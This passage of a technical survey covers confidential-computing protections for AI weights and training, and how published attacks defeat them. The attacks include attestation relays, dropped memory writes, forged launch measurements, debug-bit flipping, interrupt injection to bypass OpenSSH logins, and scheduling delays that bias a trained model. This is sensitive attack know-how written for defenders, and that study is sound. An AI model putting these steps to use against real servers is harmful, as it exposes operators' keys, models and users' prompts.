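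*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies diversion in Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally identifies a server. The client learns which software it has reached but not whose machine is running it, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server running the same software. If that server has a working TEE, the prompt is still protected unless the attacker has put an interposer in the server.

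In a relay attack, the report comes from the expected guest, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker forwards the client's challenge to the guest and presents the fresh report as its own. A nonce doesn't prevent this because the attacker forwards it with the challenge, so the report must also contain something that ties it to that specific connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven candidates for that something. The document is an internet draft accompanying a paper accepted at the ESORICS 2026 conference. They tested four single values:

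- the nonce that the client sends in any TLS handshake;
- a separate nonce for attestation;
- the early exporter, a value that TLS computes near the start of the handshake;
- the server's public key.

The other three candidates combine the attestation nonce with the early exporter, with the server's key, or with both. An analysis using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, proved all seven insecure. In each, the guest produces its report during the handshake, before the key that will encrypt the prompt exists, and none contains a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

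The proof assumes that the server's private key can leak. When the report includes the matching public key, a relay works only if the attacker also has that private key. TEE.fail stole an OpenSSL key from an AMD guest, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable where physical attacks are possible. Sardar and colleagues argue that the key could also leak without a physical attack, because poor random numbers could make it guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that returned insufficiently random values while signalling success, though Sardar and colleagues do not show that it exposed any actual attested TLS service.

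They reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. It received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the affected projects responded differently:

| Implementation | Binding method | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and server's key | Acknowledged the attack and redesigned the protocol; published two further critical advisories in August 2026 |
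| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Attestation nonce and server's key | Published advisories in July and August 2026, the second of them critical |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Attestation nonce and server's key | Archived the code in July 2026 |
| Meta's Private Processing | Client's TLS nonce, later attestation nonce and server's key | Still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
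| Privasys | Not listed | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI concedes that the products examined did not reach even the weakest of the analysis's three levels of binding. Oina and Miladinovic later announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI had reached the second level, which ties the report to the keys that encrypt the handshake. Contrast's status is less certain. Sardar and colleagues still called it vulnerable in early September, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published later that month, limits the flaw to versions before 1.16.0.

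Meta's case shows how easily a reviewer can miss the problem. Meta added the client's TLS nonce to stop attackers from reusing old reports, and Trail of Bits accepted this as a fix. The nonce does prevent reuse, but it is the first of the seven methods that failed against a live relay. For new designs, Trail of Bits recommended a stronger value derived from the record of the whole handshake.

Sardar and colleagues compare their score of 7.5 with TEE.fail's lack of a CVE and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unconvincing. TEE.fail has no score because the chip makers exclude physical attacks, and a forged report does at least as much damage as a relayed one.

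Their main recommendation, to attest after the handshake, is sound because the client and the machine it has reached then share a secret, and the attestation report can include a value derived from it. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the guest, with different secrets, so the guest's report will not match what the client expects. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a related method for existing applications, TLSLatch. TLSLatch attests the origin of the server's current contribution to the session key and holds back the client's sensitive traffic until the check succeeds.

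In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), an executive at the confidential computing software vendor Anjuna, stresses that the flaw lies in one kind of protocol and leaves the hardware and attestation itself intact. Van Lare instead recommends attesting the guest first, giving it a secret, and building the private connection from that secret. This suits weights well because the developer's key server already works similarly. Van Lare also claims that this makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not pass attestation. That is true of a machine without a TEE, but an attacker who starts the same image on their own genuine TDX server will pass, receive the secret, and can then attack the server's memory with an interposer.

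To rule this out, the key server has to verify which machine it is communicating with. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard attestation gives a remote verifier no independent way to tell where a TEE is or whether someone is relaying its reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation on whose premises physical attacks are infeasible. The design is also meant to stop relays, on the reasoning that stealing the server's key would require physical access. If Sardar and colleagues are right that keys can leak in other ways, the design would stop only some relays.

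Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. An attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere then cannot be used to obtain the weights, because the key server will not release them to that processor. Meta has moved towards this by limiting which CPUs its system trusts and publishing the identities of authorised hosts in external logs.

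## Keeping the guest's memory unaltered and up to date

An attestation report describes a guest at launch. After that, the guest's weights, prompts and training state sit in the host's memory chips, at locations the hypervisor chose. The job can produce correct results only if each read returns what the guest last wrote to that location. AMD and Intel enforce this mainly by controlling who may write to each page of memory. Their processors do not check that the memory chips return the latest data, and researchers have found several ways to make a confidential VM work on old or altered data.

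### Page ownership

Memory encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from replaying a page's old ciphertext or changing its translation tables so that an address the guest uses maps to a different page. Both attacks worked against SEV-ES.

SEV-SNP blocks them with the reverse map table. This table has an entry for every 4 KiB page of the server's memory, which records who owns the page and, if the owner is a guest, the guest address at which the page belongs. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, explain how the processor uses it:

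1. The processor translates the address a program asked for into a physical page, using the guest's tables and then the hypervisor's.
2. It looks up that page in the reverse map table. It checks that the owner is the guest now running, and that the recorded guest address matches the one it has just translated.
3. If either check fails, it raises a fault and refuses the access.

If the hypervisor swaps two of a guest's pages, it causes a fault because each page now appears at an address that does not match its entry in the table. If it tries to write old ciphertext over a guest's page, the write fails the ownership check. The IOMMU, a unit that filters devices' access to memory, uses the same table to let devices reach only pages that the hypervisor owns.

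The table is stored in ordinary memory and is protected by its own entries. The entries for the pages that hold the table stop the hypervisor from editing it, but nothing protects the table until AMD's secure processor has written those entries at startup. *RMPocalypse* (2025) calls this a catch-22 and exploits it on all three processor generations that supported SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5).

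Intel's TDX instead lets only the TDX module, not the hypervisor, edit the translation tables for a guest's private memory. These tables, called secure page tables, are encrypted under the guest's own key. To give a guest another page, the hypervisor has to call the module, which writes the new entry.

TDX also protects each 64-byte line of memory in one of two modes. In the default mode, logical integrity, each line carries a bit marking it as belonging to a confidential VM, so that the processor can keep other software from accessing it. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a keyed check value to every line, and data fails the check if someone has altered it in the memory chip or encrypted it under a different guest's key. The choice of mode greatly affects what an attacker with an interposer can do.

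### What freshness would cost

Ownership checks only work on requests that pass through the processor, so they don't catch a memory module that keeps an old line when it should have stored a new one. The old ciphertext was encrypted with the same key for the same address, so it decrypts correctly. A check value doesn't help either, because the module stores it with the data, and the old check value matches the old data.

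To notice the problem, the processor needs a version number for each line, kept where an attacker cannot turn it back along with the data. Consider a server with 1 TiB of memory, which is 2^40 bytes:

- At 64 (2^6) bytes per line, the server has 2^34 lines, or about 17 billion.
- An 8-byte counter for each line takes 2^37 bytes, or 128 GiB, an eighth of the memory it protects.
- The counters are far too big to fit on the processor chip. They have to go into the same untrusted memory, where an attacker could replay them too.
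- A hash tree solves this. It combines each group of eight counters into one hash, each group of eight hashes into another, and so on up to a single root that stays on the chip. Since log₈(2^34) is about 11.3, the tree needs 12 levels.
- With 8-byte hashes, the tree adds roughly 18 GiB, for a total of about 146 GiB.

Verification also slows memory access. To verify one line, the processor has to fetch its counter and check the hashes up to the root, and each write changes the counter and all of those hashes. Caching helps because the top eight levels together take up less than 5 MiB. A read whose counter and lower hashes are not in the cache would still need five extra reads from memory. Reading weights in order would need fewer extra reads per line, because eight neighbouring lines share one line of counters.

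Intel's first SGX processors ensured freshness, with this kind of overhead, for a protected region of about 128 MiB. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that TDX, SEV-SNP and the newer, server-sized version of SGX leave out freshness so that they can cover large memories. AMD aims for a guest to read either its own last write or an error, but without freshness this depends on every write reaching the memory chips.

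### Illustration: a lost training update

The optimizer is the part of a training program that applies gradients to the weights. Some jobs keep its data in CPU memory to save space on the GPU. Suppose one of the weights stored there is 0.80, and the optimizer lowers it to 0.75.

1. The guest writes 0.75. The processor holds the new value in its cache for a while, and reads return 0.75.
2. The processor needs the cache space, so it encrypts the line and sends it to memory. An attacker makes this write disappear. Memory still holds the ciphertext for 0.80.
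3. In the next training step, the guest reads the weight. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly, and the guest gets 0.80.
4. The optimizer subtracts the next correction, 0.02, and writes 0.78. The correct value is 0.73.

Losing one weight update among billions would hardly matter, but an attacker who kept discarding writes to the same lines of memory could freeze part of the model while the rest continued to learn. The training log would still list every step as complete. If the attacker froze the weights that a round of safety training was supposed to change, that training might have little effect.

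A hash tree would expose the attack at step 3, because the line would be older than the version recorded in the tree. Software could do something similar by keeping a checksum of the optimizer's data in the GPU's protected memory, which an interposer on the CPU's memory could not reach, but computing the checksum at every step would slow the job down. Keeping it in CPU memory would not help, since the attacker could discard that write as well.

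### Debug access and forged measurements

Published attacks rarely target the weights directly, because it is easier to corrupt the metadata that the TEE keeps about each guest. AMD stores the metadata in an encrypted 4 KiB page called the guest context page, and Intel has a similar control structure. Both contain the guest's debug setting and launch measurement, and an attacker can get access to the weights by changing either one.

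While debug mode is on, the hypervisor can have the secure processor or the TDX module decrypt the guest's memory. A well-configured key server releases the key to the weights only if debug mode is off, so an attacker lets the guest start normally, pass attestation and receive the key before turning debug mode on.

Encryption does little to prevent this. The attacker cannot choose the setting's new value, but any change to the ciphertext makes that block decrypt to effectively random bits, so the debug bit has a 50% chance of being on. If a debug request fails, the attacker changes the ciphertext again, and on average needs two tries. Once the bit is on, the hypervisor can request the guest's memory in plaintext, including the weights.

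To forge a measurement, the attacker starts their own guest with any software they like and replaces its recorded measurement with that of the approved image. The hardware then signs a report containing the false value, and the key server accepts the report and sends the key to the attacker's guest. Unlike debug access, this works even if the customer has never run a guest on that machine.

### Attacks that discard writes

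In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues describe what was, to their knowledge, the first software attack to break the integrity of SEV-SNP. The attack uses a processor instruction that empties the cache without first saving its contents to memory. A malicious hypervisor pauses the guest just after a chosen write, saves to memory any cached data it wants to keep, and discards the rest, including that write. When the guest resumes, it reads the old value. The reverse map table offers no protection because the hypervisor never reads or writes the guest's pages.

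Dropping a single write can be enough to take over a guest. When a program calls a function, it first saves the address it should return to. If that write is dropped, the program may return to the site of an earlier call with the wrong function's result. Researchers used this to log in to an OpenSSH server without a password. They also dropped a write during an RSA signature, which produced a faulty signature that revealed the private key within six seconds. They developed the attacks on SEV-ES, where the hypervisor can follow a guest's progress more easily, and also demonstrated the RSA attack on SEV-SNP.

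Intel processors are not vulnerable to CacheWarp because they disable the instruction it exploits while SGX is active, and TDX relies on SGX for attestation. AMD released microcode and firmware updates for Milan, its Zen 3 server processors.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde present an attack that discards the writes that set up the reverse map table. An AMD server processor has several small chips connected by the Infinity Fabric, which sends each request to memory or to a device according to routing rules. At startup, the motherboard's firmware sets the rules for devices, then sends the secure processor a request to lock them. The attack installs a version of the firmware that skips the lock. This is within AMD's threat model because AMD does not include the motherboard's firmware in the trusted computing base.

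They then found that, for requests from the secure processor but not from the CPU cores, the fabric applies the device rules first, even if the request is for memory. The researchers assigned the reverse map table's addresses to a device that did not exist. When the secure processor wrote out the table, the writes never reached memory, and startup finished without an error. Memory still contained the table the hypervisor had prepared, which allowed the hypervisor to edit the table itself.

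From there, the researchers could overwrite the guest context page. Over 1,006 runs, they needed an average of 1.97 tries to turn on debugging, close to the two expected by chance, and took 1.59 milliseconds. The guest could not detect the failed tries. Forging the launch measurement worked every time.

Schlüter and colleagues blame two flaws. The secure processor's firmware did not check that the routing rules were locked, and the hardware sends some memory requests to devices. Firmware can fix the first flaw, but fixing the second may require a new generation of processors. The researchers could test only Zen 5, but AMD has also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. A customer using the EPYC 9005 series, for example, should require an SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 5 in the attestation report.

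*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that needs neither modified motherboard firmware nor misdirected requests. The hypervisor can use a setting to make the secure processor ignore the CPU's caches. The secure processor then reads outdated values from memory, and an older copy in a CPU cache can later overwrite any new value it writes. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the guest context page and turn on debugging.

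DDRop uses a $159 interposer to discard writes after they leave the processor. When a DDR5 module's error checking finds a damaged command, the module ignores the command and alerts the processor. The interposer damages the command for a chosen write and blocks the alert, so the module drops the write and the processor does not send it again. The Hacker News describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory. DDRop also works with the memory running at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow it down.

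On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the creation of secure page tables. When the hypervisor provides a page for a new table, the TDX module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops these writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker placed there earlier, which decrypts into working table entries. The attacker's own guest can then map its addresses to any physical memory on the server, and this step succeeded every time.

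What the attacker can do next depends on TDX's integrity mode:

| | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another guest's memory or metadata | Yes | No, because data written under the attacker's key fails the check |
| Turn on another guest's debug mode and read its memory | Yes, with a 50% chance per try | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own guest | Yes | Yes, because the guest and its metadata share a key |

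After copying a victim's memory, the researchers restored the original ciphertext, so the victim kept running with no sign of the attack. Cryptographic integrity would have protected that victim. But it does not protect the weights if the key server relies on attestation alone, because the attacker can start a malicious guest, forge its measurement and request the key. A customer who asks for cryptographic integrity still has to verify where the machine is and who can open it.

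De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with AMD SEV-SNP guests, but they forged attestation only on Intel TDX.

### Attacks that redirect reads and writes

BadRAM, published in 2024, gives one memory cell two addresses. Each memory module has a chip that stores the module's size. An attacker rewrites this chip, usually with brief physical access to the machine, so that the module reports more memory than it has. The processor then uses addresses that have no memory behind them, and the module directs these to cells that already have an address. The reverse map table protects the first address if a guest owns it, but the hypervisor can reach the same cell through the second. Schlüter and colleagues attribute the attack to a missing check for such duplicate addresses, called aliases. BadRAM used aliases to bypass the reverse map table and forge attestation.

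AMD and Intel responded with firmware that checks for aliases at startup. Battering RAM, an attack from 2025, evades this check with an interposer that creates aliases only after startup. According to Keysight (2025), the interposer costs under $50 and works by disconnecting two address lines so that different addresses lead to the same cell. The researchers used it to read and write SGX memory in plaintext and to falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. The attack works only on the older DDR4 memory, because DDR5 sends addresses in a different format.

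BreakFAST needs no physical access. It is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without a privilege gets a privileged component to use it on their behalf. The component here is AMD's secure processor, which can change control registers throughout the chip that the hypervisor cannot. The attack has four steps:

1. The hypervisor starts a guest of its own with debugging allowed, so that it can legitimately ask the secure processor to write to that guest's memory.
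2. It moves the address range of some control registers so that they overlap this memory.
3. It requests a debug write. The secure processor checks that the destination belongs to the guest and approves the request, but the hardware gives devices priority over memory and delivers the data to the control registers.
4. The hypervisor uses this access to switch off the IOMMU's ownership checks. Any device it controls can then read and write the memory of every guest on the server.

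Giersfeld and colleagues used BreakFAST to forge attestation and to turn on debugging in other guests. They identify three causes: the secure processor uses its full privileges even for routine requests, the hypervisor can move control registers to addresses already used by memory, and the hardware gives the registers priority where the two overlap. Fixing any one of these would probably stop BreakFAST, but the other two could still be used in a different attack. AMD accepted that BreakFAST was in scope and published an advisory, according to the researchers' *BreakFAST* (2026) page.

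Mior attacks the same startup step as Fabricked. It redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page by the ETH Zurich group behind these attacks on the Infinity Fabric. The device was a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers believe that the secure processor checks its writes by reading them back. The card could return the expected values, so the check passed while part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table, remained unwritten.

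The researchers then turned on debugging, which let them read and write a guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also forged a launch measurement. Both attacks worked even when ciphertext hiding, the feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, was turned on. The attacks need a suitable device, but that is no obstacle on an AI server, which may contain eight GPUs.

Mior is unrelated to the flaw that AMD fixed after Fabricked, and the researchers say it works with or without that fix. This suggests that the problem goes deeper than a few missing checks. SEV-SNP assumes that the secure processor's requests reach the intended memory, but software that AMD does not trust controls much of the configuration that determines where they go. Fabricked, Staleus, BreakFAST and Mior each broke that assumption in a different way. More attacks of this kind are likely until AMD changes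 how the hardware routes these requests.

### An attack on execution state

An attacker can also make a guest misbehave without altering its memory. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer holds the current position in it. In *StackWarp* (2026), Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues show how a malicious host can shift this pointer while a guest is running.

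The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two programs at once on shared circuits. One of these circuits, the stack engine, tracks changes to the stack pointer. The researchers found an undocumented bit that turns the stack engine on or off for both programs. Because the core does not keep the two programs synchronized, an attacker running one of them can use the bit to move the stack pointer of the other, the guest, by a predictable amount.

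The guest then reads correctly decrypted, up-to-date data from the wrong place. Page ownership checks do not detect this, and a hash tree for freshness would not either. On SEV-SNP guests, the researchers recovered an RSA private key, bypassed OpenSSH's password check, gained root access and took control of the kernel. The flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, including Zen 5 machines that were fully patched when tested.

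AMD has issued microcode updates for StackWarp. A customer can also avoid the attack by disallowing SMT in the guest's policy. AMD's attestation reports include this policy, so a key server can refuse keys to any guest that permits SMT. Without SMT, each core runs only one program at a time, which reduces throughput on busy CPUs. The loss may be small for inference that runs mostly on a GPU.

### Comparing the attacks

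The attacks differ in how much access they need and in whether the manufacturer has offered a fix.

| Attack | Access needed | Tested hardware | Reported success | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | Hypervisor | EPYC 7252 (SEV-ES), 7313P and 7443 (SEV-SNP) | 90% for the RSA attack without stepping through instructions one at a time | Microcode and firmware for Milan |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | EPYC 9135 | 100% for forged attestation | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
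| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | 100% | Accepted as in scope; advisory and CVE |
| DDRop | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a brief visit | DDR5 servers with TDX, Scalable SGX or SEV-SNP | 100% for corrupting TDX page tables | Physical attacks excluded |
| BadRAM | Hypervisor and an altered memory module | SEV-SNP servers | Forged attestation | Alias checks at startup |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 | 100%, in 1–25 milliseconds | Accepted as in scope; advisory and two CVEs |
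| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Four complete attacks, with a predictable effect | Microcode updates |

All the attacks that need only software are on AMD, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel too, but gave up because Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. Their work on AMD was possible because AMD has published much of the source code for its secure processor's firmware. They cite a Google Project Zero review that looked at malicious motherboard firmware on TDX and found no weaknesses, though the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. CacheWarp is clearer evidence in Intel's favour, because Intel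 had already disabled the dangerous instruction.

A customer's main defence against the software attacks is to have the key server require a minimum firmware version. This should work even against attacks that forge measurements. Fabricked and Mior change what the secure processor has stored about a guest but do not replace the processor's firmware, so the version in the report should still be accurate. The customer has to raise the minimum after each new fix and remains exposed to any flaw that AMD has not yet fixed.

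Requiring a minimum version does not stop DDRop, because the attack exploits the absence of freshness and works on an up-to-date TDX system. AMD and Intel leave such physical attacks out of scope, so a specification for valuable weights should state that current confidential VMs do not guarantee fresh memory against someone who can install an interposer. It should also name who is responsible for preventing that access to the server, from the factory onwards. Files that the guest saves to disk need separate protection against being replaced with old versions, since even a hash tree over all of memory would not cover them.

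## Handling interrupts, time, randomness and scheduling supplied by the host

A guest whose memory is intact can still behave incorrectly if the host gives it bad information. The hypervisor allocates the guest's processor time, delivers its interrupts and usually supplies its first clock reading, and the guest's software acts on what it receives.

Format checks can stop malformed input, which exploits a bug, but not a correctly formatted message with a false value. False values are harder to defend against because the code that receives them is working as intended.

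### False answers to system calls

Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file or providing more memory. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) studied systems that protect a program from a malicious kernel, the core of the operating system. It showed that the kernel could still make the program undermine its own security just by choosing the numbers that system calls return.

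When an inference program asks the kernel for a free block of memory to hold a prompt, a malicious kernel can return the address of memory the program is already using, perhaps for the list of people allowed to download the weights. The program then copies the prompt there and overwrites its own list with text that the attacker wrote, so the kernel never has to touch the protected memory itself.

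The program can prevent this by refusing any address that overlaps memory it already uses. It can also reject a reply that reports more bytes read than it asked for. But such checks only work when the program can recognise a wrong answer. *SGX-LKL* (2019) first defines what a secure interface to the host would look like, then designs the rest of the protected software around it.

A confidential VM avoids most Iago attacks because the guest's own kernel handles system calls. That kernel still depends on the host for interrupts, device messages and some information about the processor.

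### False interrupts in confidential VMs

An interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing and run kernel code called a handler. Each interrupt has a number that selects the handler. The hypervisor must be able to send interrupts to a guest, for example to report that a network packet has arrived, but it can also send interrupts that make no sense.

Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Heckler*, used interrupt 0x80, which old 32-bit Linux programs trigger to make a system call. Its handler reads the number of the requested call from a register, eax, and puts the result in the same register. The researchers used this to log in to a guest without the password:

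1. The attacker enters a wrong password. The password check in OpenSSH, the remote login program, fails and leaves 0 in eax.
2. Before OpenSSH uses that value, the hypervisor injects interrupt 0x80.
3. The guest's kernel treats the interrupt as a system call from OpenSSH. The call fails, and the kernel writes the error code −4 to eax.
4. OpenSSH takes any value other than 0 as a correct password and lets the attacker in.

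A similar attack on sudo, which grants users administrator rights, then gave the attacker full control of the guest. If the guest has already passed attestation and received its keys, the attacker can read the weights.

On AMD SEV-SNP, a single injection into OpenSSH succeeded 44.71% of the time on average, and the attack on sudo always worked. Both attacks always worked on Intel TDX, but there the researchers had added a waiting loop to the target programs to avoid having to time the interrupt. The TDX result shows that the interrupt gets through and has the intended effect, but not that an attacker could time it against an unmodified program.

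The Linux developers fixed the 0x80 problem differently for each design. In a TDX guest, the kernel now ignores the interrupt if it came from outside. That check is not enough on AMD, where the hypervisor can also inject interrupts another way, so Linux turns off support for 32-bit programs by default in SEV guests. Few AI servers need that support. An inference guest can also run without a remote login service, which removes the easiest target.

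*Heckler* (2024) found 11 more interrupts that affect programs on SEV-SNP. The guest's kernel passes these on as signals, such as "arithmetic error", and a program may have its own handler for them. Scientific software might respond by replacing a value or discarding a result. The researchers used false signals to change the results of statistical and text-analysis programs written in C, Java and Julia. TDX hardware blocks these interrupts. They are hard to filter in software on AMD, because the kernel would sometimes have to redo a calculation to find out whether an error was real. The paper's conference slides still listed this part of the problem as unfixed on SEV-SNP.

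AMD responded that its hardware has features that should prevent such attacks but that Linux did not support them, SecurityWeek reported. The features are two optional modes, restricted and alternate injection. Schlüter and colleagues object that these modes change how interrupts reach the guest without specifying which ones to reject. The two positions are compatible, since the modes let trusted software inside the guest filter interrupts, but someone has to write the filter. A specification for SEV-SNP should therefore require one of these modes and a filter.

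### False requests to share data

*WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) attacks the #VC exception, which AMD created specifically for confidential VMs. Some instructions need the hypervisor's help, but the hypervisor cannot read the guest's registers, so the processor raises #VC when the guest runs such an instruction. The guest's handler looks up the reason, copies the necessary registers into shared memory, and copies the hypervisor's answer back.

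The hypervisor could inject #VC and supply a false reason for the exception. The handler would then either expose a register that should have stayed private or overwrite one with the hypervisor's value. By repeating this, the researchers could read and write any part of the guest's memory. On a Zen 4 server, they recovered the encryption keys of a web connection in about six seconds, disabled a firewall and opened a root shell.

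The attack makes about nine eight-byte memory reads per second, so copying a 100-gigabyte model this way would take more than 40 years. An attacker with a root shell can instead use it to send the weights out of the guest.

AMD wrote a Linux patch that makes the handler check whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception. The patch was meant to stop attackers from running their own code, but the patched handler still leaked eight bytes in April 2024 because it copied the register before making the check. Schlüter and colleagues argue that hardware should block the injection, since a hypervisor never has a legitimate reason to send #VC.

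### False exceptions and signals in SGX

The programs that SGX protects, called enclaves, usually include a runtime that handles exceptions and communication with the untrusted operating system. Two attacks target these runtimes.

*SmashEx* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2021) attacks an enclave by triggering an exception just as the enclave returns from a call to the operating system. At that moment, the enclave's registers, including the stack pointer, briefly hold values that the operating system chose. The runtime's exception handler saves its data at the address in the stack pointer and so overwrites part of the enclave's own memory. This let the researchers read the enclave's secrets and take control of its execution. Of the 14 runtimes they examined, 10 were vulnerable, including those from Intel and Microsoft, which both companies later updated.

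The attack is possible because an enclave cannot make SGX delay exceptions during an operation that must not be interrupted. Graphene-SGX avoided the attack because its handler checks where the exception occurred and completes any unfinished entry steps first. Other runtimes were safe because they handled exceptions on a separate stack or did not let enclaves handle them at all.

In *Sigy*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea behind Heckler to SGX. They had the operating system send signals for events that never happened, and found that 7 of 14 runtimes passed them on to the program. One target was a Java machine-learning library that discards new data after an arithmetic error. With 240 false signals during training, they raised a classifier's error rate from nearly 0% to 66%. In another test, they cut a neural network's accuracy from 97.09% to 59.27%. That test is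 weaker evidence because they had added the vulnerable handler themselves and the attack made training more than 50 times slower, which a customer would probably notice.

Gramine, the successor to Graphene-SGX, now compares each reported error with the processor's protected record of why the enclave stopped. This does not help with signals meant to come from outside, such as an administrator's instruction to reload a configuration file. Ahoi Attacks' *Sigy* page, by the same researchers, says that programs that need such signals have no defence. A designer can avoid needing them by having administrators send instructions over an authenticated connection.

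### False clocks

A virtual machine usually gets the date from the hypervisor when it starts, then keeps time with a counter in the processor. In an ordinary guest, the hypervisor can also alter the counter readings. A host that controls the clock can cause several problems for an AI job:

- Certificates: someone has stolen the private key for a certificate that expired last month. If the host sets the guest's clock back two months, the thief can use the certificate to impersonate the server that supplies training data.
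- Licences: a customer may run a model until 31 December, and the operator keeps the clock at 30 December.
- Logs: a developer backdates a training run so that it appears to have finished before a new rule took effect.

The defence starts with a counter that the hypervisor cannot change. TDX provides one, and SEV-SNP offers one as an option, Secure TSC. The counter measures elapsed time but does not give the date, so the guest also has to ask an outside time server for a signed reply that includes a fresh random number. Suppose the signed time is 12:00:00 and the counter shows that two seconds passed between request and reply. When the reply arrives, the time is between 12:00:00 and 12:00:02. If the host delays the reply, this range gets wider, and the guest can reject the reply if the range exceeds some limit.

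The host can still pause the guest just after the guest checks the date. For a licence, the owner can require the guest to obtain a new approval every hour and to stop if none arrives. The guest needs only the counter for this, and the owner keeps control of the final date. For logs, an outside service can sign a hash of each new entry together with the current time. An auditor should accept that an entry existed by a certain date only if the service had signed its hash by then.

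### Predictable random numbers

Software generates random numbers from a secret starting value, or seed. Operating systems usually build the seed from the exact timing of unpredictable events, such as interrupts, and a virtual machine may get extra random bytes from the hypervisor. A hostile host controls both the interrupt timing and these bytes, so it may be able to work out the seed and every number derived from it.

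The most serious result of predictable random numbers is a guessable encryption key, which would let the host decrypt prompts or impersonate the guest. Training also uses random numbers to order the examples, and a host that knows the order can time an attack on a particular batch. In differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one person, the training program adds random noise to the gradients. A host that knows the noise can subtract it, but only if it can see the noisy gradients, as it might when several organisations train a model together and share them.

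The main defence is RDRAND, an instruction that gets random numbers from a generator inside the processor. If RDRAND fails, the guest should stop rather than rely on the host. Since 2024, Linux has done this if RDRAND fails while a confidential guest is starting. The Zen 5 flaw mentioned earlier shows that a processor's generator can also fail without reporting an error, so the guest should hash together numbers from several sources. The result is unpredictable as long as one of them is. On SEV-SNP, one source can be a key that the secure processor derives from the chip's own secrets.

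If a guest starts with predictable numbers, a key server cannot fix the problem by sending it random bytes after attestation. The server would encrypt those bytes with the key that the guest had already generated, so a host that had guessed the key could read them too.

### Delaying workers to corrupt a model

The host also decides when each part of a guest runs. Delays usually only slow the work down, but in some training programs the result depends on which worker finishes first. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed how a malicious operating system could use this to damage a model trained inside an SGX enclave without changing any data or code.

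Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses the gradient, g, to adjust the current weights, θ:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · g(θₜ₋₁)

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment. Programs usually reduce it as training goes on.

In asynchronous training, several workers share the weights and update them without waiting for one another. A worker may calculate its gradient from older weights, θₛ, and apply it after other workers have moved on:

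θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · g(θₛ), where s is less than t − 1

Such stale updates normally do little harm, because the workers run at similar speeds and none falls far behind. The operating system can change that by pausing a worker for as long as it likes. The researchers describe three attacks:

- Lowering accuracy. The operating system pauses a worker early in training, when α is 0.1, and releases it at the end, when the other workers are using 0.001. The late worker still uses its old learning rate, so its updates are on a scale 100 times larger and push the weights away from a good solution.
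- Biasing the model. The operating system waits until a worker happens to draw a batch with too many examples of one label, and pauses that worker. Its large, late update then pushes the model towards that label.
- Using stale weights. Near the end of training, the operating system lets many workers read the same weights, each with a batch biased towards the same label. It then releases their updates one after another. Each is small, but together they move the model in one direction. This works without an old learning rate but takes many more workers, and the researchers tested up to 1,000.

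Suitable batches occur by chance. With ten equally common labels, a batch of 64 contains about six examples of each. Over 200 passes through the 50,000 training images, the researchers expected one or two batches with about 19 examples of a chosen label. The PyTorch program they attacked used a fixed, public seed, so anyone could work out the contents of every batch in advance. If the seed is secret, the operating system can instead watch which images a worker reads, provided it can tell which images share a label.

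They tested the attacks on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Before the attack, the model classified over 90% of the 10,000 validation images correctly and assigned about 10% of the images to each class. The table gives results for the biasing attack with three target classes, averaged over ten runs.

| Batch size | Share of batch with the target label | Delayed workers | Images assigned to the target class |
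|---|---|---|---|
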